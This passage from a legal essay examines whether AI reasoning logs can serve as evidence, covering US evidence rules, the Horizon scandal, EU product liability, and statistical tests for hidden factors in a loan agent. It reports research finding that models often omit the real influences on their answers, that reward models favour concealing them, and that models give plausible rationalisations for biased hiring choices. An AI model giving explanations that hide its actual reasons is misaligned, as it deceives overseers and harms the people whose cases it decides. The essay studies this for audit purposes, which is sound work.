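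How the other rules apply depends on what a party wants to prove with the log:

| What the party wants to prove | Example | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The text exists | The bank's system received this summary | The record is authentic |
| Someone knew what it said | The loan officer read it before approving the refusal | The record is authentic and the officer saw it |
| A statement in it is true | The agent checked Marsh's income | The process behind the statement is reliable |
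| It gives the reason for the decision | Her debts caused the refusal | The agent's stated reasons are reliably its real ones |

A letter about faulty brakes can prove that a garage received a warning, even if the brakes were fine. Similarly, if Marsh obtained a trace in which the agent wrote that it would treat her district as a bad risk because many immigrants live there, she could use it to prove that the bank had a warning of possible discrimination on its own servers, whether or not that reasoning caused the refusal. The bank's use of its summary is much more demanding, because it wants the jury to believe that the explanation is true.

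### Authentication and certified records

Rule 901(a) requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the bank says it is. This is a low bar. The employee who runs the logging system could testify that she exported the file from it. If Marsh suspects tampering, she can say so to the jury, but her suspicion won't normally keep the log out.

The bank may not need a live witness. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a qualified person to certify in writing that a record came from an electronic system that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) allows similar certification for copies, usually by comparing digital fingerprints. A Rule 902(14) certificate would show that the court's copy matches the file on the bank's server, but the fingerprints would still match if an employee had edited that file before it was copied.

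A certificate of accurate results could also mislead a court about a reasoning log, because several systems helped produce the log. The bank's technician can certify that the logging software saved exactly the text it received, but not that the developer's summarising model shortened the trace correctly or that the agent's stated reasons were its real ones. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposes changes to the federal rules, similarly states in a draft note (2026) that certification under Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but doesn't assure reliability.

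The rules on originals create another problem for summaries. Under Rule 1002, a party that wants to prove what a document says generally has to produce the original. A printout of the summary is enough to prove what the summary says, but the summary is not a copy of the raw trace. Rule 1006 allows summaries of material that is too long to examine in court, but only if the other side can inspect the originals. Marsh's bank has only an encrypted version, so it would probably have to ask the developer for the raw trace.

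### Nineteen opinions on Rule 901(b)(9)

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a record by describing the system that made it and showing that the system "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a *Texas Law Review* essay, found only nineteen federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed authentication under this rule. The evidence was admissible, or potentially so, in twelve of them.

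Only two of the parties offering evidence had relied on the rule and, judging by the essay's figures, both succeeded. In thirteen cases, the court mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge as another option. Nearly all the evidence came from fairly complex electronics, such as phones, computers, vehicle trackers and an Apple AirTag in a case about missing mail.

The nineteen opinions can't show how often lawyers use the rule, because many records reach a jury without a written ruling, but they are better evidence of how judges understand it. A Mississippi court refused to treat data from a UPS truck as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. A New York court declined to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages in bulk, partly because the government's certificate did nothing to establish their reliability. Both courts considered whether the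 contents were accurate, although authentication normally concerns only a record's origin.

In Marsh's case, the same confusion could lead a judge to require too much proof or too little. If Marsh wanted to prove only that the agent wrote something about her district, the judge might wrongly demand proof that the agent's explanations are accurate. If the bank wanted to prove the reason for the refusal, the judge might wrongly accept a certificate about the logging software as enough.

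Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9) and assess AI evidence by its reliability. Daniel Capra, who drafts proposals for the committee, agrees that the rule confuses authenticity with reliability, but warns that repeal could make it harder to authenticate readings from electric scales and blood pressure machines. The nineteen cases suggest the effect would be small. ComplexDiscovery's *Courts at the Crossroads* describes a proposal to keep the rule but replace "accuracy" with validity and reliability, and to require parties to disclose the training data and algorithms behind AI evidence.

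### Hearsay and the missing cross-examination

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it unless an exception applies. But Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person asserts, so text that a machine produces by itself normally falls outside the hearsay rule.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of illegally re-entering the United States claimed that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors offered a Google Earth image with a marker north of the border, labelled with GPS coordinates. The appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed and labelled it automatically from the coordinates, so there was no human statement to exclude. It would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labelled it by hand. The court treated the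 risk of machine error as a matter for the authentication rules.

If a loan officer had written the same thirty words in a memo, the bank would need an exception to the hearsay rule, probably the one for business records in Rule 803(6). It would have to show that someone with knowledge made the memo at the time, as a regular practice, and Marsh could object that the source was untrustworthy. Oddly, the agent's log avoids these conditions because no person wrote it.

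A person's statement is still hearsay when it appears in a machine's log. The figure for Marsh's debts may have come from other lenders' reports to the credit bureau, so the bank might need the business records exception to admit it. The bank can use the income she typed in against her because it is her own statement. She can likewise use the bank's refusal notice against the bank. If a compliance officer copied the agent's summary into the notice, the bank can hardly dismiss the summary as something a machine wrote.

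The hearsay rule exists largely because nobody can cross-examine an absent speaker. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules says the rule probably doesn't fit AI, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and an AI process can't be cross-examined. That leaves Marsh without the protection of cross-examination. The committee suggests that opponents could use expert testimony or point to inconsistent outputs, and that judges could warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

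If Marsh can get access to the same system, an expert can run the agent with a different postcode and see whether it still refuses her. That gives her an advantage over someone facing a human witness, since a loan officer can only guess what he would have done if she had lived elsewhere. Asking the agent in court why it refused her would be much less useful, because it would just write another explanation.

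### Expert reliability

Rule 702 sets a higher standard for expert testimony. The judge must find it more likely than not that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that the testimony is based on enough facts, that the expert's methods are reliable, and that the expert applied them reliably to the case.

Suppose the bank's expert reads the summary and tells the jury that Marsh's debts caused the refusal. Marsh's lawyer would ask how often the agent's stated reasons match its real ones. The bank might cite Young's experiment, in which models acknowledged hints about 70 percent of the time, and argue that 70 percent meets the "more likely than not" standard. But that standard describes how sure the judge must be that the method is reliable. A judge could be completely sure that a method fails three times in ten, and exclude it for that reason. The 70 percent also comes from exam questions,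 so it is weak evidence about loan applications.

An expert who had run a counterfactual test on the application would be in a stronger position, because Marsh's own expert could repeat it.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert witness in a New York state court had used Microsoft Copilot to check his calculation of damages, but couldn't remember what he had asked it. The judge asked Copilot a similar question three times and got a slightly different answer each time, ranging from about $948,000 to $951,000. The court ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that a hearing should decide whether it is admissible.

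### Proposed Rule 707

The bank might try to avoid Rule 702 by offering the log through the employee who exported it instead of an expert. That employee may know nothing about how the agent works. The committee worries about this kind of gap and gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system. It has proposed a new Rule 707 to address the problem.

According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Under that draft, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the same standards as expert testimony.

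Supporters of proposed Rule 707 included the American College of Trial Lawyers, which argues in its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* that AI output often works like expert testimony and needs the same scrutiny. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already use AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Other commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet. Most commenters considered the term "machine-generated" too broad.

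A more serious objection was that the rule might backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence, because a party could see it as permission to replace an expert with software. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". Roth is right about the current rules, but the draft's failure to say when a party could do without an expert was still a weakness.

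The committee responded with a substantial redraft in May 2026:

| | 2025 draft | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | Machine-generated evidence, except from simple scientific instruments | Products of artificial intelligence |
| Standard | Refers to Rule 702 | Writes out requirements like those in Rule 702 |
| Expert | No separate requirement | Ordinarily required to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence |
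| Notice to the other side | Not mentioned | Required |

In exceptional circumstances, the redraft would let a judge accept other proof of reliability, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The accompanying note suggests that judges consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce its output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party hasn't proved the method reliable, though validation studies may make up for the missing explanation.

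The committee held off on publishing the redraft for comment so that it could consult technology experts first. The rule can't take effect before December 2029, according to the *Texas Law Review* essay's calculation. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests that the delay may show whether the problem is big enough to justify a rule.

That consultation took place in Boston on 15 October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an opening panel on deepfakes with experts from OpenAI, Meta, universities and the federal standards institute. The committee does not appear to have announced a decision to advance Rule 707 since then. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, so a judge in Marsh's case would probably have to apply the existing rules.

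### Whether Rule 707 would cover a reasoning log

The redraft applies to an AI product only if Rule 702 would apply to a human witness who gave the same evidence. The redraft probably wouldn't apply to an event log entry showing that the agent opened Marsh's profile, because ordinary software made the entry and it contains no expert opinion. The redraft probably wouldn't apply to the summary either, if Marsh used it only to prove what the agent had written.

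It is less clear whether Rules 702 and 707 apply to the bank's use of the summary. A loan officer who explains her own decision is an ordinary witness, since she needs no expertise to report her reasons. The bank could argue that the agent's summary is equivalent to her testimony, so neither rule applies. Marsh could answer that the summary is more like an engineer's opinion on why a complex program produced a result, which requires expertise.

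Marsh has the better argument. Courts let the loan officer testify because she has personal knowledge of her reasons and has to answer questions about them under oath. Experiments give no basis for assuming that a model has similar knowledge of what drove its output. But the committee's note doesn't discuss explanations that a model writes about its own decisions, so a judge could rule for either side. Roth's suggested term, "computer-generated conclusions", would make the answer clearer, because it would cover the claim that Marsh's debts caused the refusal but not an entry showing that the agent opened a file.

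If the rule did apply, the bank could not use the summary to prove that the agent's summaries are reliable. It would need separate tests of their reliability.

### A forged reasoning log

The committee is also considering a rule on deepfakes, which could matter if someone forged a log. Suppose that after Marsh complained, a bank employee asked a chatbot to write a convincing log about her debts and saved it as the agent's. The forgery would read much like a real log, so Marsh couldn't expose it by studying the text.

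Under draft Rule 901(c), she would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated the log. The bank would then have to persuade the judge that the log was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901(a) sets. The draft's definition of generative AI includes systems that create text, but the rule shouldn't affect a genuine AI-written trace, because the bank would be presenting it as what it is.

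According to Brinsa, Capra has suggested facts that could support the first step, such as inconsistent timestamps, missing metadata and a missing original file. Marsh would probably need the bank's own records to find these. The bank could answer most such suspicions with an outside timestamp from the day of the refusal.

The committee has not approved this draft either. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey in early 2026, only 15 had seen a party challenge evidence as a deepfake. The survey could not measure how many fakes went unchallenged.

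### Recent rulings on AI records

The most prominent American rulings on AI records in 2025 and 2026 concerned prompts and answers rather than reasoning traces. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, a judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. In November she ordered it to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026. In *United States v. Heppner*, a court ruled in February 2026 that legal privilege did not protect documents a fraud defendant had created with Claude.

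These rulings suggest that a developer can't refuse to disclose a trace merely because its policy is to delete logs or because the logs contain private conversations, but the rulings don't decide whether a developer must disclose one. If Marsh's raw trace still existed, she could ask the court to order the developer to produce it, and the judge would weigh the trace's likely value against the cost and the developer's interest in secrecy.

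If the bank had deleted its records, the court might be less able to help her. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it. Automatic deletion after 30 days, before anyone expected a lawsuit, would not normally show that intent.

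### The Horizon cases

Courts can also rely too much on event logs, even though these have looked more trustworthy than reasoning logs throughout Marsh's case. The British Post Office scandal is the clearest example. In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster who ran the branch and often prosecuted. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data.

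One of them was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. In 2010, a jury convicted her of stealing about 74,000 pounds, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with 38 others.

In 2019, the High Court found that the early version of Horizon was not remotely robust, that faults in the system could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. One fault appeared at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, when the screen froze as a sub-postmaster tried to record a transfer of 8,000 pounds to another location. Each further press of Enter recorded the transfer again, until the total reached 32,000 pounds. The branch then seemed to be missing 24,000 pounds, and even a perfect copy of the record would have shown this false shortfall.

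The law made such errors harder to challenge. Until 2000, anyone who used computer records in an English criminal case had to prove that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. The sub-postmasters rarely had such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known faults. Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for more disclosure before her trial but didn't get what they needed.

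Marsh would face the same imbalance, since the bank and the developer control the agent, the logs and any record of past errors. American federal courts don't simply presume that a computer is right, but a certificate under Rule 902(13) could have much the same effect as that presumption if nobody examines it. An employee of the company whose system is in question may sign the certificate, much as Fujitsu staff vouched for Horizon.

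In 2020, the barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists proposed that a party relying on a computer system should first disclose the system's known faults, security measures and record of changes. If these gave reason for doubt, that party would have to prove that the system was reliable. For a loan agent, the disclosure could include changes to the model and to the bank's instructions, and results from earlier validation tests.

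In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reforming the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested treating output from complex software differently from everyday digital evidence such as text messages and photographs. The presumption was still in force at the end of 2025. Parliament had acted faster on the convictions, passing a law in May 2024 that quashed hundreds of them.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

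The EU has moved some of the risk of missing evidence to the company that holds it. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products, including software, that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Suppose Martin Reed had his allergic reaction in a French hospital that used an agent its vendor began selling in 2027. He could show the court his chart, which records his penicillin allergy, and the agent's summary, which says he has none. Under Article 9, if his evidence makes the claim plausible, the court must be able to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the vendor to present the evidence in an understandable form, which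 could matter for thousands of lines of event logs.

If the vendor fails to disclose relevant evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the agent was defective. The vendor can rebut the presumption, for instance with tests showing that the agent reliably reads allergy records. Courts must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. Reed would not have to explain how the model works to benefit from this second presumption.

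The directive also covers manufacturers of defective components. If a defect in the language model made the agent defective, Reed could sue the model's developer, which may be the only company with a readable raw trace, and ask for the trace more directly than he could through the vendor. The directive does not make a trace conclusive. Reed would still need to prove that a defect caused his injury, and the event log might do that by showing that the agent never opened the allergy page.

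A vendor that deleted the trace years earlier might argue that it has nothing to disclose. The presumption against a defendant that withholds evidence refers to evidence at its disposal, so national courts will have to decide how to treat evidence a company destroyed before the claim. A vendor with no logs would also find it harder to rebut any presumption against it.

Marsh could not use the directive in a European court. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not a refused loan or discrimination alone. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive, which would have helped people obtain evidence about high-risk systems in a wider range of claims.

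## How much weight a reasoning log should carry

Several of these laws can apply to the same company, and their requirements differ. The table compares them on the four questions from Marsh's case: whether a record is unaltered, whether it is complete, whether the events it describes happened, and whether the stated reasons caused the decision.

| Law or guidance | What it requires or expects | Question it asks | Does a reasoning log answer it? |
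|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic records of events relevant to risk and monitoring | Did the events happen? | No |
| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 | Evidence that a model is sound and performs well; excludes generative AI | None of the four; it concerns the model's overall quality | No |
| US broker rules | Business communications and orders, with protection against hidden changes | Unaltered? Complete? | Only if the log is itself a communication |
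| Medicare rules for hospitals | Signed entries that justify the admission and support the diagnosis | Complete? Did the events happen? | Not unless a clinician adopts the text |
| HIPAA | Records of activity in systems with health data | Did the events happen? | No |
| FDA rules on electronic records | A trail of every change and deletion | Unaltered? | No |
| FDA test for decision software | A basis that clinicians can review, including the inputs | Complete? | In part, beside the source documents |
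| Regulation B | The principal reasons the lender actually considered | Did the reasons cause the decision? | No; it suggests reasons to test |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The procedure and principles actually applied | Did the reasons cause the decision? | No; it suggests reasons to test |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably the same | No; it suggests reasons to test |
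| Federal Rules of Evidence | Proof that suits the purpose of the evidence | Unaltered, then whichever question the party raises | Only if the question is what the model wrote |
| Justice Department memorandum | A reliable account of what people and AI systems did | Complete? Did the events happen? | No; it supplies leads |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Disclosure of relevant evidence after a plausible claim | Did a defect cause the harm? | No; it may support a claim |

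A reasoning log is much better evidence of what a model wrote than of why it decided as it did. Marsh wants to know why, and few of these laws require proof of what the model wrote. Companies will probably offer logs to supervisors anyway, because the text already exists and looks like an explanation.

### How a supervisor could misread the text

Suppose a supervisor asks whether Marsh's bank refuses people because of their postcodes, and the bank sends 10,000 summaries, none of which gives a postcode as a reason. An agent that uses postcodes but doesn't mention them could produce the same summaries, so the supervisor could be wrong to close the case. If the model consistently leaves out the postcodes it uses, 10,000 summaries are barely better evidence than one.

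*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports a hiring example in which Claude Sonnet 4 received the same résumé for two candidates, with only the name and pronoun changed. The model accepted one candidate, Tamika Williams, and rejected the other, giving plausible reasons each time. Someone who read either explanation alone would find nothing wrong with it. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, likewise concludes that watching a model's reasoning is not enough to catch hidden influences.

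A supervisor could also blame the bank for text that had no effect on the decision. Suppose Marsh's raw trace included the sentence "She lives in the northern district, where defaults are high", followed by her debt ratio and the refusal. The sentence suggests that her address counted against her, but the agent might have refused her wherever she lived. *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter* (2026) separately measures whether a trace contains suspicious text and whether the answer depends on the trace. If the supervisor skipped the second measurement, the bank might remove postcodes from its files without fixing the real cause of its bad refusals.

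Punishing companies for what their models write in reasoning logs could also make the logs less honest. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) used GPT-4o as a reward model, the kind of model that scores responses during training. It gave higher scores to responses that did not disclose the influence of a hint than to those that did. This evidence is indirect, because Chua and Evans had no access to the reward models that developers use. But it suggests that if developers reward reasoning logs for looking good, models may learn to disclose less without changing how they decide.

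### How people judge decisions when they can read the reasoning

Even a supervisor who knows all this still has to resist well-written text. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how people judge answers they can't check. They recruited high school graduates and showed each of them eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with an AI's answer to each. Half the answers were wrong. The participants had to say whether each answer was correct, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The researchers divided them into five groups of 25, which saw different material beside the answer:

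| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The raw trace from DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the raw trace accepted more correct answers than people who saw only the answer, but they accepted wrong ones about as often. These figures are less alarming than the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points could be chance. The apparent advantage of showing arguments on both sides is one of those differences, though the idea deserves a larger trial.

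More worryingly, when participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7 percent of the time, and 43.9 percent of the answers they accepted were wrong. They judged answers correctly 55.8 percent of the time when they found the trace helpful and 66.7 percent when they found it unhelpful. In 83 percent of cases, participants also said that the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written those arguments afterwards. The figure for the actual traces was 56.5 percent.

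So readers may prefer a tidy account that has no connection to the computation. A bank supervisor has more expertise than these participants and can ask for Marsh's payslips, which should make false statements about her income easier to catch. But much like the participants, the supervisor cannot tell from reading the log whether the argument it gives led to the refusal.

Readers also find it harder to notice what is missing than what is wrong. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one case each, with an image, a short moral scenario, and a model's reasoning and verdict. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and planted one kind of error in the rest. They asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error:

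| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| A missing premise or step | 39.4% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |

Readers missed about six in ten omissions, and the missing steps barely reduced their agreement with the verdict. Park and colleagues also varied the tone. Compared with a neutral tone, words such as "definitely" and "obvious" cut the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39 percent, while readers' agreement and trust stayed about the same.

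An auditor would probably do worse than this study's participants at catching an omission such as Marsh's postcode. The participants could see the image and scenario, so they had a chance of noticing that the reasoning skipped something important. The reasoning about Marsh's debt ratio has no such gap for an auditor to notice.

Other experiments support the general concern. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw a single response trusted an unfaithful explanation as much as a genuine one. They also cite Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés using a simulated AI biased toward some races. Even when the bias was moderate,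 participants followed its recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. That experiment tested recommendations rather than traces, so it applies more directly to the loan officer who approved Marsh's refusal than to a supervisor reading the log.

Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when they could see sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models persuaded people of false answers to science questions. Participants who received feedback relied less on an adviser that had often been unhelpful, though their adjustment was far from perfect. A supervisor could apply both findings by opening the source documents beside the log and checking the agent's error rate before reading its reasons.

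### What a mention and a silence are worth

A supervisor can also calculate how far a log should change their mind. Suppose the question is whether the agent used Marsh's postcode, and the supervisor starts with these assumptions:

- There is a 50 percent chance that it did.
- If it did, there is a 25 percent chance that the trace gives the postcode as a reason. This is roughly the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints.
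- If it did not, there is a 1 percent chance that the trace gives the postcode as a reason anyway.

None of these figures comes from real loan files, and the last is simply a guess. In 1,000 cases like Marsh's, they would produce the following results:

| | Trace gives the postcode as a reason | Trace is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the postcode | 125 | 375 | 500 |
| Agent did not use it | 5 | 495 | 500 |
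| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

If the trace gives the postcode as a reason, the chance that the agent used it rises from 50 percent to

125 / 130 ≈ 96%

If the trace is silent, the chance falls only to

375 / 870 ≈ 43%

The bank's log is therefore much stronger evidence against the bank than for it. The log is 25 times as likely to mention the postcode when the agent used it as when the agent didn't. But the log often leaves out the postcode in both cases, so an omission is only weak evidence that the agent didn't use it.

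Lawyers give weight to admissions because people know the consequences of damaging statements about themselves and seldom make them unless they are true. A model has no comparable stake in the bank's legal position. When its reasoning log mentions a factor, that is strong evidence the factor played a part only if such mentions are rare when it didn't, and someone has to measure how often they occur in those cases.

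The results change considerably with other assumptions:

| Starting chance that the agent used the postcode | Mentions it if used | Mentions it if not used | Chance after a mention | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 1% | 96% | 43% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% | 86% | 49% |
| 50% | 70% | 1% | 99% | 23% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| 50% | 25% | 10% | 71% | 45% |
| 10% | 25% | 1% | 74% | 8% |

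Even at a rate of 70 percent, about the average in Young's experiment, a trace that doesn't mention the postcode would leave almost a one in four chance that the agent used it. The bank would need a rate of about 95 percent before the omission became a good defence. The chance in the last row is low almost entirely because it started at 10 percent, and the omission only reduces it to 8 percent.

The bank also cannot rely on a favourable rate from another setting, and would have to measure its own agent's rate for each factor. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a professor's opinion in 59 percent of the cases where it changed the answer. The rate was 25 percent for a black square beside the suggested option, 6 percent for an answer the researchers had inserted into the model's side of the conversation, and close to zero when a user asked whether it was sure.

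The rate of false mentions depends heavily on what counts as a mention. If a supervisor counted remarks that dismiss a factor as irrelevant, such as Grok 4.1 Fast's remarks about applicants' backgrounds, false mentions could be far more common than 1 percent, and a mention would prove very little. Chua and Evans used a better rule. They counted a mention only if the trace described the hint's effect on the answer, rather than just repeating the hint.

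Summaries weaken the bank's defence further. If the summarising model dropped half of all mentions at random, the chance would still be 96 percent when the summary included a mention, but 47 percent when it didn't.

### Testing the postcode directly

Even a 96 percent chance is a reason to run a counterfactual test, because the test may give the bank much better evidence with little effort. Suppose the bank reruns Marsh's application 100 times with her real postcode and 100 times with a postcode from another district. The agent refuses her 62 times with the real postcode and 41 times with the other one, a difference of 21 percentage points.

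Some of that difference could be luck. For two groups of independent runs, the standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if the bank repeated the whole test, is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 100) ≈ 0.069

The 95 percent confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

0.21 ± 1.96 × 0.069, or about 7 to 35 points

The interval excludes zero, so the bank has good evidence that the postcode raises the agent's chance of refusing her, but it can't tell whether the effect is small or very large. With 1,000 runs of each version and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 17 to 25 points. With only 20 of each, it would run from about −9 to 51 points. That range includes zero, so the bank couldn't tell whether the postcode had any effect.

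The test measures the agent's tendency, but Marsh's own refusal was a single run. Suppose that switching to the other postcode never turns an approval into a refusal. Then 41 of the 62 refusals would have happened anyway and 21 would not, which gives about a 34 percent chance that Marsh would have been approved with the other postcode. That might be enough under a law that forbids the bank to consider postcode at all. It would be too little for a claimant who has to prove that she would probably have received the loan otherwise.

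The most basic limit is that the bank needs the same agent. If the developer has retired the model, testing its successor doesn't show how the original behaved. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework allows for this kind of problem by suggesting that banks adapt their validation to models that vary between runs or that suppliers update continuously. A bank could test a sample of refusals every month and save the results, so that it still has them if a complaint arrives two years later, after the model is gone.

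Random variation also makes a single changed answer weak evidence. Chua and Evans set their models to avoid deliberate randomness and still found that answers switched about 1 to 5 percent of the time because of leftover randomness or small changes in wording. A yes on one version of Tamika Williams's résumé and a no on the other therefore can't establish that the name mattered, but the same split over hundreds of pairs could. Testing many factors also makes false positives more likely. If a bank tests 20 factors that have no effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, it has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one false effect, assuming the tests are independent. The bank should repeat any positive result on new runs before acting on it.

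The hardest limit concerns stand-in variables, facts that carry information about something else. Marsh's ethnic origin appears nowhere in her file, but her postcode, surname or place of work may suggest it. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites research showing that hiring tools can disadvantage a group even when their designers exclude protected characteristics from the inputs. If the bank changes only the postcode, the agent could still infer her ethnic origin from the rest of the file, so a test that found no postcode effect would not clear the agent of ethnic discrimination.

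Researchers use stand-ins deliberately for the same reason. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models identical résumés with different names to measure the effect of gender. It adapted the method from a study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers identical résumés with names that suggested different races. But a name can also suggest age or social class, and a postcode can suggest house prices. The test measures the effect of the detail the researcher changed, so the researcher still has to argue for what that detail represents. Changing several stand-ins together, and then separately, would give the supervisor more information.

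### A standard for each kind of claim

No regulator has adopted a single standard for reasoning logs, but existing proposals cover most of what such a standard would need. The amount of proof required should depend on what the company wants to establish with the log.

A supervisor should require an event log from software that the agent can't alter for any claim about what happened. In *Your Chain-of-Thought Is a Story, Not an Audit Log*, Pan (2026) gives the example of an agent writing that it checked a user's permission. Pan calls this "evidence of narration, not evidence of execution", because no one can tell from the agent's text whether the check ran. *EPISTEME* provides the separation between the agent and its journal, and Sharif's draft standard provides the hash chain and outside timestamps.

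Most current tools may not protect their logs against tampering. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, found no mention of signatures or any other tamper protection in the descriptions of the monitoring systems it compared. A log without these protections is only as trustworthy as the company holding it, which is often the company under investigation in an audit.

A claim about what the system was given should be supported by the full prompt, the documents and tool results that reached the model, and the exact model version. Jankov and Piernot identify these as records companies often lack, and FINRA suggests that brokers consider logging several of them. A reasoning trace can also help show what the model received. If Marsh's trace contained the figure 4,987.32 euros, which appears on her payslip and nowhere else in the recorded inputs, the payslip almost certainly reached the model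 by a route the event log missed. The trace can be good evidence of that even if it misrepresents the reasons for the refusal. If the trace did not mention the payslip, however, that would not prove that the model never received it.

A claim about why the system made a decision needs the most proof. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* calls for evidence that separates a true account from a rationalisation, and the redraft of Rule 707 would require proof of reliability for some AI evidence. For Marsh's refusal, that means repeated counterfactual tests on the same version of the agent. If the bank also wants to rely on a factor's absence from its logs, it should first show how often its agent discloses that factor.

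*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) argues that an audit trail assembled from logs shows how a system behaved but not its reasoning. To establish the reasons, it instead proposes building systems that work through defined steps and produce a tamper-evident record as they run. This would work well for steps that ordinary software carries out, such as comparing a debt ratio with a limit. If a language model carries out the step, the record could still leave out the postcode, as a TRACE record could. Kognitos, a software vendor, recommends logging the specific rule that a system cites at the moment of decision, which has the same strength and weakness.

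*Follow the Norm* (2026) argues that accountability has always depended on the explanations people give to those judging them, since nobody can observe what went on inside. It therefore considers an explanation that a model writes after its decision useful audit evidence, because it reveals the priorities the model expresses and may link them to its training. This is a fair reason to study how a model justifies itself. If an agent's explanations often treat a district as a sign of bad character, the bank has a problem whatever caused each refusal. But Regulation B and the GDPR require the reasons that actually applied, and an acceptable justification can't replace them.

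The calculation above suggests that a trace giving a forbidden factor as a reason should be enough for a supervisor to open an investigation and require the bank to run the test. The supervisor shouldn't close an investigation just because a trace omits the factor. If the bank can no longer run the test, the supervisor can record that the cause is unproved, much as Chang and Chang would let a system leave a claim undecided.

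### Cost and the incentive to delete logs

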